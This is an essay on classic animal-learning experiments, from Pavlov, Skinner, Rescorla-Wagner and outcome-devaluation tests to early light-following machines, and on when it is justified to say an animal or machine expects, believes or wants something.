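Pavlov measured saliva partly because drops are easy to count and partly because people are less tempted to read human feelings into a gland than into a dog's movements. A minor operation brought the opening of a salivary duct out onto the dog's cheek or chin, where a small funnel caught the saliva. Even the experimenter's blinking affected the dogs, so a Moscow businessman paid for a laboratory in Petrograd with a trench around it and soundproof partitions between dog and experimenter.

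To produce a conditioned reflex, the experimenter repeatedly presents something that has no effect on salivation, such as the beat of a metronome, and follows it with food. In one demonstration with a trained dog, the metronome alone started salivation after 9 seconds and produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. The dog also turned to where its food usually appeared and licked its lips. Food put directly into a dog's mouth produces saliva within a second or two without training, but dogs have to learn to salivate at the sight of food. Zitovich raised puppies on milk alone and found that the sight of bread and meat did not make them salivate until they had eaten some several times.

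Pavlov thought it added nothing to say, as an onlooker would, that the dog expects food. He compared an inborn reflex to a private telephone line and a conditioned one to a call through the exchange, where someone first has to complete the connection. He argued that once we know which conditions complete the connection, we can control the reflex entirely and need not consider the dog's subjective state.

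This is a serious version of the redundancy objection because it proposes a specific mechanism. However, Pavlov called what the metronome does "signalization", and a signal is always a signal of something. Whether he could do without attributing an expectation to the dog depends on whether the mechanism predicts when animals learn. Later textbooks described the mechanism as simple pairing, in which a stimulus that repeatedly accompanies food comes to produce the response to food.

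### Whose superstition?

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that reward works on actions just as automatically. His 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described an experiment on eight hungry pigeons. Every 15 seconds a clock swung a food hopper into the cage for 5 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

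Skinner argued that a bird becomes more likely to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when the hopper arrives. It is then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthens the habit further. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. Skinner compared the birds to a bowler who twists an arm after the ball has gone, and wrote that the pigeon behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food.

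Skinner cautiously wrote "as if" and put "superstition" in quotation marks. John Staddon has argued that the account nonetheless persuaded people by inviting them to empathise with the pigeon. A reader who has worn a lucky shirt to an exam can attribute a similar belief to the bird unprompted.

Four of the six pigeons in Staddon and Simmelhag's *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) received free food, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. Virginia Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record what they did in each second after a feeding. On the 12-second schedule, the birds began each interval with varied activities, such as turning in circles, flapping their wings or walking about with their beaks pointed at the ceiling. After 6 to 8 seconds they changed to a single activity and kept it up until the food came. In all four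 birds, this activity eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

Accidental reward does not explain the pecking. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so food most often followed this behaviour. On Skinner's account, the behaviour should have become stronger. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it, in one case between the seventh and eighth sessions, although that bird had not pecked in any earlier session. The pecking also followed the timing of the food. On the irregular schedule, food sometimes came 13 seconds after the last feeding and sometimes 21 seconds after, but never in between, and two of the birds pecked slightly less around then.

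Skinner may have projected "superstition" onto some of his pigeons. A pigeon that turned in circles because it took turning to bring food should have turned most when food was due, but Staddon and Simmelhag's birds turned mainly in the part of the interval when food never came. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's birds had done the same. If so, the word described card players and bowlers better than those pigeons. It fits one of Skinner's other birds better. That bird was fed once a minute and hopped from foot to foot, faster once 10 to 20 seconds had passed. After the feeding ended, it made more than 10,000 hops before it stopped. The later experiment does not rule out accidental reward as the cause of that habit.

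Skinner's mechanism failed too, so dropping the word "superstition" and keeping the mechanism would not have corrected the mistake. A better ascription is that the pigeons expected food at a certain time. Staddon and Simmelhag wrote of behaviour "in anticipation of food". They also considered a less mental alternative, that the time since the last feeding comes to produce the pecking that food itself produces. They found that this described most of their results but not all. It did not fit one bird, whose settled activity just before food was, for a while, holding its head in the opening, and it does not explain why the pecks landed on the wall.

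They also cite an experiment by Williams and Williams on pigeons. Pigeons start to peck a disc that lights up shortly before food arrives, even if pecking is not required. In the experiment, a peck turned off the light and canceled the food, but the pigeons went on pecking. Such a bird may still have learned to expect food when the disc lights up, but "it believes that pecking brings food" is a poor description of what it learned, since pecking prevented the food.

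### Equal pairings, unequal information

If pairing is the mechanism, two animals given the same number of pairings should learn the same amount. The psychologist Robert Rescorla tested this by measuring fear in rats. A hungry rat will press a lever steadily for food but stops when frightened, so the drop in pressing during a tone measures how much the rat fears the tone.

Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, gave 24 rats twelve two-minute tones a day for five days, and brief electric shocks. Eight of the rats received twelve shocks a day at random, so a shock was equally likely with or without the tone. Another eight had the same schedule, but Rescorla left out every shock that would have fallen outside a tone. Both groups received the same average number of shocks during tones, about 2.4 a day. The rats shocked only during tones stopped pressing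 the lever when they later heard the tone, while the rats shocked at random carried on almost as usual. The last eight rats received only 2.4 shocks a day, at random times, and they did not come to fear the tone either, so the total number of shocks doesn't explain the difference.

A second experiment, with ten groups of eight rats, varied the chance of a shock during the tone and the chance of a shock at other times. Fear of the tone rose with the first and fell with the second, and the rats showed little or no fear when the two were equal. Rats with a 10% chance of a shock in each two-minute tone, and no shocks otherwise, feared the tone considerably more than rats with a 40% chance whether or not the tone was on, although the second group had experienced about four times as many pairings of tone and shock.

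In a 1966 experiment, Rescorla gave one group of dogs shocks only when the tone was absent. The tone then made those dogs less fearful than they were without it, so they had learned something about the tone even though it was never paired with a shock. Rescorla later considered the possibility that shocks outside the tone merely distract the animal from it, but distraction does not explain what these dogs learned.

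These results contradict the textbook mechanism of pairing, but anyone who thought the rat uses the tone to tell when a shock is likely would have predicted them. They therefore also count against the redundancy objection, as long as pairing is the proposed mechanism.

Rescorla complained in *Pavlovian Conditioning* (1988) that textbooks still described conditioning as pairing two stimuli. He called the animal "an information seeker using logical and perceptual relations among events" and said it brings its own preconceptions to the task. For example, rats associate illness with a taste more easily than with a light or a noise, while the reverse is true of pain inflicted from outside. He told his students to imagine a scientist looking for a cause. An animal learns to connect a tone with a shock under roughly the same conditions in which a scientist would conclude that the tone causes the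 shock.

Rescorla offered the comparison to a scientist only as a memory aid, but he meant "information seeker" as a description, and it goes beyond the evidence from these experiments. The rats had no control over the tones and shocks, and did nothing to find out more. The results show only that what the rats learned depended on how informative the tone was.

### A rule for learning from surprise

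Leon Kamin's well-known discovery of blocking also helped to suggest a new mechanism. Kamin first taught animals that a light signalled a shock, then presented the light and a tone together before the same shock. The animals learned little about the tone. According to Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, Kamin's intuition was that animals learn about an event only to the extent that it is surprising, and the light had already made the shock unsurprising.

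Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a rule, which they published in 1972:

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between one signal and an outcome such as food or shock. ΣV is the sum of these strengths for all the signals present on a given occasion. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero if the outcome does not occur. The numbers α and β depend on the signal and the outcome, and together set the speed of learning. Navarro, in *RW1972*, calls the sum the animal's expectation of the outcome. The difference λ − ΣV is then the error in that expectation.

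Suppose that αβ is 0.2, λ is 1 and a new tone is the only signal:

| Pairing | Expectation before (ΣV) | Error (λ − ΣV) | Change in V | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

Each pairing closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so learning is fast at first and then slows. Blocking follows from the use of a sum. If earlier training has brought the light's strength close to 1, the sum is already close to 1 when the tone first appears, so the error is close to zero and the tone gains almost nothing.

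The rule can also account for Rescorla's rats if we treat the box they are in as another signal, which is always present. Suppose that each two-minute period brings a 40% chance of a shock, with or without the tone. The strengths stop drifting when the average error is zero. Between tones the box is the only signal, so its strength settles at about 0.4. During a tone, the strengths of the box and the tone must also add up to 0.4, so the tone's strength settles at about zero. If shocks come only during tones, the box settles at zero and the tone at 0.4. These figures assume that rats learn as fast from the absence of a shock as from a shock. Siegel and Allan note that animals can therefore appear to calculate and compare two probabilities when the signals are only competing for a limited amount of strength.

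Under the rule, a signal can lose strength even when food always follows it, which sets the rule apart from the picture of the rat as a scientist. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, describes an experiment by Lattal and Nakajima in which a light and two sounds each signalled a food pellet. After training, each signal should have a strength of about 1. Lattal and Nakajima then presented the light together with one of the sounds and gave the usual single pellet. The expectation is now 2 and the error is −1, so with αβ at 0.2, the light and that sound should each fall to 0.8 after one trial. The rats became much less responsive to the sound paired with the light but still responded strongly to the other sound.

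Rescorla presents this as an animal accurately adjusting its knowledge to the current state of the world, which seems too generous. A full pellet had followed the sound whenever it occurred alone, and nothing later gave the rats a reason to think this had changed. A scientist would more likely have concluded that two signals of the same pellet do not add up to two pellets. The equation predicted what the rats did, while comparing them to a scientist would have misled us.

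The equation implies that the associations of two signals presented together should change by equal amounts if the signals are equally easy to learn about, but Rescorla later found cases in which they do not. It also treats learning that food no longer comes as a loss of the original association, but Pavlov had already noticed that a dog's response returns very quickly once feeding resumes, which suggests that some of the learning survived. The equation leaves out time within a trial, so it cannot by itself explain why Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons began pecking several seconds before the food was due.

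### Is the expectation still there?

A defender of the redundancy objection could accept all of this and reply that Rescorla and Wagner succeeded where the textbook mechanism failed. On this view, their equation predicts much of what the rat does, so "the rat expects a shock" is only a name for a sum of numbers.

But the pairing account lacked the sum. Without it, if every pairing strengthened a signal by a fixed amount, the rule would no longer predict blocking or the behaviour of Rescorla's rats. The sum stands for something that grows as an outcome becomes more predictable, that events can contradict, and that then changes to reduce the discrepancy. Those properties are a large part of what we ordinarily mean by an expectation. So it seems better to say that the rule partly explains what a rat's expectation consists in than that it makes the expectation redundant, just as discovering that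 lightning is an electrical discharge did not show that there was no lightning.

This holds only if something in the animal corresponds to the sum. An equation can predict behaviour well without describing anything inside the rat, and treating its terms as parts of the rat would then project mathematical concepts onto the animal. Some evidence suggests that the terms do correspond to something in the brain. Rescorla cites work by Thompson and colleagues on rabbits that learn to blink at a signal, which found a feedback loop in the brain through which a well-learned signal weakens the effect of the event it predicts. Schultz and colleagues found that the activity of dopamine-releasing neurons depends on the kind of discrepancy that the rule describes.

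The triviality objection is harder to answer. The rule is mathematically equivalent to the "delta rule", which engineers and computer scientists use to adjust the connections in simple neural networks. Siegel and Allan describe a network with only two layers, built by Gluck and Bower, that learns in this way to match imaginary patients' symptoms to diseases. It also reproduces a bias that people show in the same task. If obeying the rule were enough to have an expectation, this small network would expect diseases. We can accept that, but "expects" then means very little, just as "attitudes" means little in Chalmers's broad sense, in which a thermostat can have them.

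The content objection has some force here too. V is a single number that represents how strongly a signal is associated with an outcome, not what the outcome is. We write "shock" next to it because we know what the experimenter delivered. The equation would be the same whether the rat expected pain in its feet, danger in general, or nothing more specific than a reason to freeze. Experimenters can narrow this down by changing the outcome after training, as the next section describes. Rescorla refers throughout his 2003 article to the animal's "knowledge", but his experiments support only the weaker claim that the animal has a correctable expectation, and they leave the content of that expectation largely open.

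### Learning without a brain

The rule needs only something that can store a strength and change it in response to an error, which doesn't obviously require a brain. Could a plant or a single cell do that?

In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported in *Learning by Association in Plants* that pea seedlings can learn by association. They grew the seedlings in Y-shaped mazes. For three days, a fan blew from one arm before a light shone, either from the same arm or from the opposite one. Peas grow towards light, so the light corresponded to Pavlov's food and the fan to his metronome. When the seedlings reached the fork, the fan influenced which way they grew even without the light, and the direction depended on whether the light had come from the fan's side or the other side during training. The fan had no such effect on untrained seedlings. A simple response to wind would not explain this,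 because both trained groups had been exposed to wind and light, and differed only in whether the two came from the same side.

Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and analysed the results without knowing how each plant had been trained. The fans made no detectable difference. Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. They may be right, since a plant that did not respond properly to the light would have had nothing to learn. Still, Markel's experiment should carry more weight because it was larger and fully blind, and the evidence that peas learn by association is weak.

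The evidence for single cells is better, at least for a simpler kind of learning. *Stentor coeruleus* stops contracting after repeated taps on its dish, much as Jennings's *Stentor* stopped contracting at jets of water. This is habituation, which is non-associative because the cell does not have to connect one event with another. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation here too, because a habituated cell still contracts at a harder tap or a flash of light. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* examines whether earlier rounds of habituation strengthen later ones. A reviewer of the paper called such strengthening an important sign that learning in the cell resembles habituation in animals.

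UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) says that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of neurons in the human brain, and suggests that learning may be a fundamental feature of life. The study it describes, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), found that two drugs that block protein production sped up the process in *Stentor*, the opposite of their effect in animals. This result complicates the comparison with neurons, as *Stentor* may well share components with them but use those components differently.

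Researchers have also claimed that the same species can learn to associate two events, as Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* reported. This is a much bigger claim because, according to Gershman and colleagues, the prevailing view has been that single cells can learn only non-associatively. The main alternative explanation is that strong stimulation makes a cell more excitable for a while, so it responds more to everything. The right comparison is Rescorla's random schedule, in which cells receive the same weak and strong taps in an unpredictable order. If these cells become just as responsive to the weak taps, they have not learned that one tap signals the other.

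Whether a cell or a plant has learned is a separate question from whether it knows anything. Learning by association requires only that experience of how two events are related changes a later response. If a *Stentor* came to contract at a weak tap because a strong one usually followed, it would have learned by association, and it might have an expectation in the same thin sense as Gluck and Bower's network. Before saying that it knows a strong tap is coming, we would want to see it use the connection for something other than the trained response. An example would be letting go and swimming off at the weak tap, before the strong one arrived, if contracting stopped protecting it.

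## Tests of whether a rat knows what its actions bring about

A hungry rat presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After some practice, the rat presses as soon as it sees the lever. It may do this because it wants food and knows that pressing brings food, as an onlooker will say. Or each pellet may have strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the sight of the lever now triggers the press. In that case, the rat has a habit it learned by getting food, but it knows nothing about what the lever does.

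Rescorla's rats could not affect their shocks, so they do not help us choose between these accounts. Both accounts predict the same pressing as long as nothing changes. To tell the accounts apart, experimenters have to change something that would affect the rat's behavior only if it knew what its action brings about.

### Learning a maze without food

American psychologists in the early twentieth century mostly explained behaviour by habits, or stimulus-response connections. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a favourite analogy of theirs, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats learned more than habits. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and another never did. A third group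 found nothing for the first ten days, then food on day 11.

On day 12, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Its wrong turns fell from about 16 a run to about 5, while the rats that never found food still made more than 15, according to the rounded figures in UCF's *Psych in Real Life*. If food worked by strengthening the turns that lead to it, the third group should have improved gradually from day 12, much as the first group had from the start. Tolman called the result latent learning, because the rats had learned the maze earlier but had no reason to show it.

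Clark Hull of Yale, the leading stimulus-response theorist, wanted to explain such results without mentioning expectation or purpose, which he considered anthropomorphic. Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that Hull advised psychologists to avoid these concepts by thinking of an animal as a robot made "of materials as unlike ourselves as may be". The exercise does guard against projecting human purposes onto a rat, but it also invites mechanomorphism, since someone who starts by picturing the rat as a robot may never ask whether that picture is accurate.

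Hull did have a reply to latent learning. The unfed rats had received some reward, because getting out of the maze was a small reward in itself, as *Tell me why*, a 2024 paper on episodic memory, points out. That could have built up habits slowly. In the later version of his theory, Hull also separated the strength of a habit from the incentive to act on it:

tendency to respond = habit × drive × incentive

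Suppose that at a junction the rat's habit of turning correctly has a strength of 0.5, its habit of turning into the blind alley has a strength of 0.4, and its drive is 1. If the incentive is only 0.2, multiplying the values gives tendencies of 0.10 and 0.08. Hull assumed that tendencies fluctuate at random from moment to moment, so the rat will often take the wrong turn. Once it has found food, the incentive might rise to 1 and the tendencies to 0.5 and 0.4. The gap is now five times as wide, so errors drop at once, although the rat has learned nothing new about the route.

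Hull still had to explain how food at the end of a maze could affect a rat at the beginning. He and Kenneth Spence, who worked in the same tradition, proposed that parts of the eating response, such as chewing and salivating, become attached to the sights of the maze and spur the rat on. This is a real mechanism, but it weakens the case against saying that rats have expectations, because a response that comes before the food, depends on it and drives the rat towards it has much of the function of an expectation.

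Spence's own experiments gave conflicting results. In 1940 he and Ronald Lippitt reported an experiment in which rats explored a Y-shaped maze, with food in one arm and water in the other, while neither hungry nor thirsty. The experimenters later made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On their first run, the hungry rats tended to choose the food arm and the thirsty rats the water arm, so they had apparently learned where each was while wanting neither. But in a 1946 experiment, rats that had been thirsty during training kept going to the water side after they became hungry.

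Latent learning experiments showed that a rat's performance can lag far behind what it has learned, but they did not settle what the rat learns. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that some still taught that behavioural theories could not explain the results, leaving Tolman's "cognitive map" as the only explanation.

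### Places and turns

Tolman's laboratory used a maze shaped like a plus sign to test whether rats more readily learn a place or a turn. Rats started sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. In one version the food was always in the same place, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the other version the food moved so that a right turn always led to it. Rats learned the place much faster than the turn, which Tolman and his colleagues took to show that orienting towards a goal is the simpler and more primitive disposition.

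Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan got the opposite result. Their rats always started from the same arm and found food in the same place, in a plain room whose only landmark was a reflective disc ten inches across. When the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, most rats ignored it and made their usual turn. Goodman points out that this design was not a fair test of knowing a place, because running towards a single disc could also be a habit. The psychologist Frank Restle later reviewed the dispute and concluded that rats use whatever cues are useful, rather than being place learners or turn learners by nature. They tend to learn places in rooms full of landmarks, and turns in bare rooms or under stress.

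Shortcuts seemed to offer stronger evidence, since a rat cannot have a habit of taking a path it has never taken. In Tolman's "sunburst" experiment, 56 rats learned to cross a round platform and follow a winding runway to food. Tolman then blocked the runway and opened 18 new paths that fanned out from the platform. About 36% of the rats chose the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, compared with the roughly 6% expected by chance. But the only light in the room during training was a desk lamp behind the food, so the rats may have steered by the lamp. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting.

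Readers may have projected their own concepts onto Tolman as well. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that readers badly distort Tolman's famous article on maps when they treat it as an early work of modern cognitive psychology in which he renounced behaviourism.

### Spoiling the food

The mazes have a common weakness. A rat that knows its way around may still not know what a particular action brings about. The outcome devaluation test addresses this directly, and it has three steps:

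1. The rat learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. With no lever present, the rat eats that food and then feels ill, usually because the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride. After a few such experiences it refuses the food.
3. The lever returns, and the experimenter counts how often the rat presses it. Pressing now delivers nothing.

A control group goes through the same steps but does not learn to dislike the food it worked for. Both groups press less and less in the last step because no food comes, so researchers check whether the rats with the aversion press less than the controls.

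The last step must leave out the food. If pressing still delivered pellets, even a rat with nothing but a habit would soon stop, because each press would have a nasty result that weakened the habit. Without pellets, the rat has to rely on what it already learned. During training it could learn that pressing brings this food, and later it learned that this food makes it ill, but it has never pressed and then received food it dislikes. To press less from the start, it must somehow combine these two pieces of information.

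A little arithmetic shows why a habit cannot do this. Suppose that one press in ten delivers a pellet, and that a pellet is worth 10 to the rat. A rat that knows what pressing does can work out the value of a press:

value of pressing = chance of a pellet × value of a pellet = 0.1 × 10 = 1

If a rat works out the value of pressing from the value of the pellet, then when illness lowers the pellet's value to 0, the value of pressing also falls to 0. A rat with a habit has in effect stored only the value of pressing, which is 1. Events away from the lever don't change that number, so the rat will keep pressing until pressing brings an outcome worth less than 1.

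In several early tests, rats kept working for a reward they no longer wanted. Holman (1975), for example, reported that rats kept pressing a lever for a saccharin solution they would no longer drink. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, got a different result in two experiments with a better control. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing and received a second food whatever they did. Some rats then learned to dislike the earned food, and others learned to dislike the free food. The rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the others.

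Using a second food rules out some simpler explanations. Both groups had been ill, and both had come to dislike a food they used to eat with the lever present, so neither general malaise nor a dislike of the surroundings explains the difference between them. The difference depended on whether pressing the lever had produced the food they now disliked.

One explanation of this kind remained, which was that the lever itself attracts the rat. The rat sees the lever just before the food arrives, so it may approach the lever as Williams and Williams's pigeons approached the lit disc, and touch it less when the food is no longer attractive. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility in 1996 by having rats push a single hanging pole in one direction for one food and in the other direction for another. When the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less in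 the direction that had produced it. The rats saw the same pole before either food, so attraction to the pole cannot explain their choice of direction.

These results count against the redundancy objection. The habit mechanism is as specific and simple as the objection requires, but it predicts no change until the rat presses again. Anyone who thought the rat knew what pressing brought would have predicted the fall in pressing.

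### Practice and habit

In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had been rewarded for 100 presses pressed less after they learned to dislike the food, but rats that had been rewarded for 500 did not. This helped explain some of the earlier failures. It also suggested that an action can at first depend on what it brings about and later become a habit, as when people drive to their old address after moving house.

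Rats in maze experiments change in a similar way. Early in training, most rats in a plus maze return to the place where they found food when they start from the opposite arm. After long training, most make their usual turn instead. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh temporarily silenced part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, in rats at this later stage. The rats went back to choosing the place, so they had evidently not forgotten where the food was, even while they were making their usual turn. A rat that fails the devaluation test may likewise still know what the lever does.

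Practice does not always produce this change, although textbooks often treat it as a law. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that when rats had learned more than one action for more than one food, their pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In 2020 Mark Bouton and colleagues reported that an unexpected food could make a habit depend on its outcome again. Goodman also cites a study in which a simultaneous memory task blocked rats' shift from places to turns.

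The evidence that longer training produces habits is weaker still in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried to produce habits this way in five experiments, published in 2018, and failed each time. Four laboratories led by Eva Pool and others then ran a larger study with a design fixed in advance, and in 2022 reported no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that training did matter for people who were less stressed. An hour or two at a computer may be too little practice to form a habit, but the failures do mean that an action should be tested before anyone calls it a habit, even if the animal or person has done it many times.

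The test's result can also be a matter of degree. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, hold that the two systems run in parallel and that their effects add up, so a rat may press partly because it knows that pressing brings food and partly out of habit.

### What Heyes and Dickinson required

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action meets two criteria. The action must depend on a belief that it causes access to some outcome (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). The belief and desire must also combine rationally, as in the inference "I want food, pressing brings food, so I'll press".

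Devaluation changes the animal's desire but not its belief, so to test the belief an experimenter changes what the action does. The harshest way is an omission schedule, in which the animal gets food only if it does not perform the action. Wayne Hershberger did this to chicks with a food bowl that moved away when they approached and came closer when they backed away. The chicks kept running after it. By the belief criterion, they did not believe that running would get them to the food, though an onlooker would naturally say that they did.

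Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that no experiment tests a belief in isolation, because a defender can always revise some other assumption. The chicks, for instance, still reached the food about 30% of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Allen and Bekoff also thought that the criteria neglected animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings, and that a mental state with content need not be evident in this kind of practical reasoning. A predator's "search image" of its prey and a bee's map of its surroundings might be such states.

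Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accepted that no single experiment is decisive and gave an example from Dickinson's work with G. R. Dawson. Rats learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. Shifting them from hunger to thirst changed their behaviour only if they had previously had a chance to consume both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this might expect thirst alone to affect how much the rats wanted the solution, see no change, and wrongly conclude that their behaviour was not intentional, meaning that it did not rest on a belief and a desire.

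Their answer about omission schedules is more convincing than the objection. They describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal meant food. On the omission schedule, each peck canceled the food, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If occasional success had sustained a belief that pecking works, pecking should have recovered after pecks that brought food, but it recovered after the pigeon had got food by not pecking.

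On the wider question, Allen and Bekoff have the better case. Heyes and Dickinson asked how one could distinguish a state whose content does not guide action rationally from a state with no content. That is a fair question for an experimenter, but difficulty in telling two things apart does not show that only one of them exists. A person behind thick glass may flinch from a ball despite knowing that it cannot hit them. The flinch fails both criteria, but the person still has the knowledge. Similarly, the pigeon may have expected food whenever the signal appeared, even though it had no true belief about pecking.

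Heyes and Dickinson rightly insisted that some result must be able to count against an ascription, which turns the triviality objection into a rule for experimenters. They noted that people readily give mental explanations even of sunflowers following the sun, and that with folk psychology "the challenge is to make it go away". They added that evolution makes mindless behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so experimenters should test the animal where the normal rules do not hold. Fabre did this to the digger wasp when he moved its cricket.

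Other researchers have asked whether the criteria need to mention belief and desire at all. *GOALIATH*, a 2021 theory of goal-directed behaviour, finds "unnecessary theoretical overhead" in them. But *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) distinguishes belief-like states, which represent what is probable, from desire-like states, which represent what is valuable. This distinction is useful for understanding the devaluation test, in which illness changed how much the rats valued the food without giving them any new evidence about what the lever did. A single stored number for "how good pressing is" could not have represented the two separately.

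### How much the rat has to understand

A short computer program that multiplies an outcome's probability by its value could pass the devaluation test. The test is still not trivial, because the natural null model, a program that only strengthens habits, fails it. So do many real rats after long training. The test detects whether information about an action's outcome is stored separately from the value of that outcome. The short program shows only that this kind of organisation can be simple. Whether it is enough for belief in a fuller sense remains an open question.

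The test is a weaker answer to the content objection. It shows that what the rat has learned distinguishes one food from another, which the single number in the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not, but it leaves open how the rat distinguishes them. "Pressing brings a sugar pellet", "pressing brings something sweet" and "pressing brings the stuff that made me ill" all predict the same fall in pressing. Experimenters could narrow these down by spoiling a different food that shares only the sweetness, or only the texture, of the one the rat had worked for. Allen (1995) argues in *Intentionality* that with enough such comparisons we could state an animal's belief in human words, though at length, by cancelling the associations that do not apply.

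Passing the test also does not require the rat to have concepts. Shea and colleagues (2008) describe immediate sensitivity to devaluation as the signature of goal-directed decisions, and leave open how far such decisions use concepts even in people.

A rat could also pass such a test by learning that pressing and food go together, without grasping that pressing produces food. An experiment that Blaisdell and colleagues published in 2006, discussed in Blaisdell (2008), examined whether rats distinguish seeing an event from causing it. Rats learned that a light came before a tone and, separately, that the same light came before food. When the tone later sounded alone, the rats looked for food, as if they had inferred from the tone that the light had occurred. When they produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever, they looked for food less often. We would expect this if they understood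 that their press, not the light, had caused the tone.

Dominic Dwyer and colleagues suggested in 2009 that a rat busy pressing a lever has less opportunity to visit the food tray. Blaisdell's group had included, for comparison, a noise that had itself come before food. Rats looked for food about equally often whether they had produced that noise or merely heard it, which should not have happened if pressing just kept them from the tray. The dispute is over whether other laboratories can replicate that result. If they can, "the rat knows that pressing brings food" may be closer to the truth than "the rat has learned that pressing goes with food", though neither sentence describes how the rat represents the pellet.

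## Light-seeking machines and the thermostat

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a rat, so experimenters have to infer what it knows from what it does. A machine's builders can name every part, so if knowing the mechanism ever makes mental words redundant, it should do so for machines. Yet people have talked about wants, fears and beliefs even when describing several very simple machines.

### The electric dog

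In March 1912 John Hays Hammond Jr., an American inventor of radio-controlled torpedoes, sent his engineer Benjamin Miessner a rough sketch of a machine that would follow a light. Miessner recalled in *On the Early History of Radio Guidance* (1964) that Hammond had been reading Loeb on why moths fly into flames. Miessner built the machine with a mechanic, Joseph Broich, and it became known as the electric dog.

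The dog was a box about three feet long on three wheels. Two lenses at the front, which looked like large eyes, each focused light on a selenium cell. Selenium's electrical resistance falls when light strikes it, so light on either cell switched on the driving motor. Light on only one cell also switched on an electromagnet that turned the rear wheel, and the machine swung round until the shaded cell was lit too. With both cells lit, it ran straight ahead at about three feet a second. It followed a hand torch around a room and stopped when the torch went out or got too far away.

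Loeb thought the best proof that animals are machines would be a machine that moved towards light as they do, and in 1918 he announced that Hammond had built one. He concluded that there was no more reason to attribute a lower animal's movement towards light to sensations of brightness, pleasure or curiosity than to attribute the machine's movement to them.

The dog shows that something can follow a light without any such sensation, but not that moths do so in the same way, since more than one mechanism can produce the same behavior. The dog itself had two designs. In Hammond's sketch, two electromagnets pulled the steering arm in opposite directions, much like the balanced muscles in Loeb's theory. Miessner saw that the sensitive relays Hammond needed could not carry enough current for steering, and he wrote that the version he built was "quite different".

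The finished machine also lacked the graded turning for which Loeb had his best evidence, because its steering was either on or off. If two unequal lamps were each bright enough to trip a relay, it would presumably have driven straight on, whereas Loeb's barnacle larvae turned towards the brighter lamp by an angle that depended on how much brighter it was. Loeb counted the dog as support for his theory of tropisms because the theory had inspired it, but building a machine to follow a theory cannot show whether animals follow it too.

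The onlooker's explanation, that the dog wants the light, is worse. Something that wanted the light would probably look for it when it disappeared, but the dog just stopped. Miessner was inconsistent about this. *Electric Dog* (2007), a short history of the machine, quotes his prediction that a torpedo steered in this way would become a real dog of war, "without fear, without heart", and with the single purpose of overtaking and slaying its prey. He denied the torpedo human qualities but then gave it a purpose that belonged to whoever launched it.

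### Tortoises and vehicles

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two "tortoises" in Bristol, named Elmer and Elsie, that were harder to predict. Each had one light cell, one touch contact and two vacuum tubes. The light cell turned with the steering wheel, scanning the room. When it picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove towards the lamp. A very bright light restarted the steering, so the tortoise swerved away. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive and bright light no longer repelled the tortoise, which could then enter a brightly lit hutch and recharge. A visitor could say that the tortoise was hungry and going home to eat, and would often have predicted its destination correctly.

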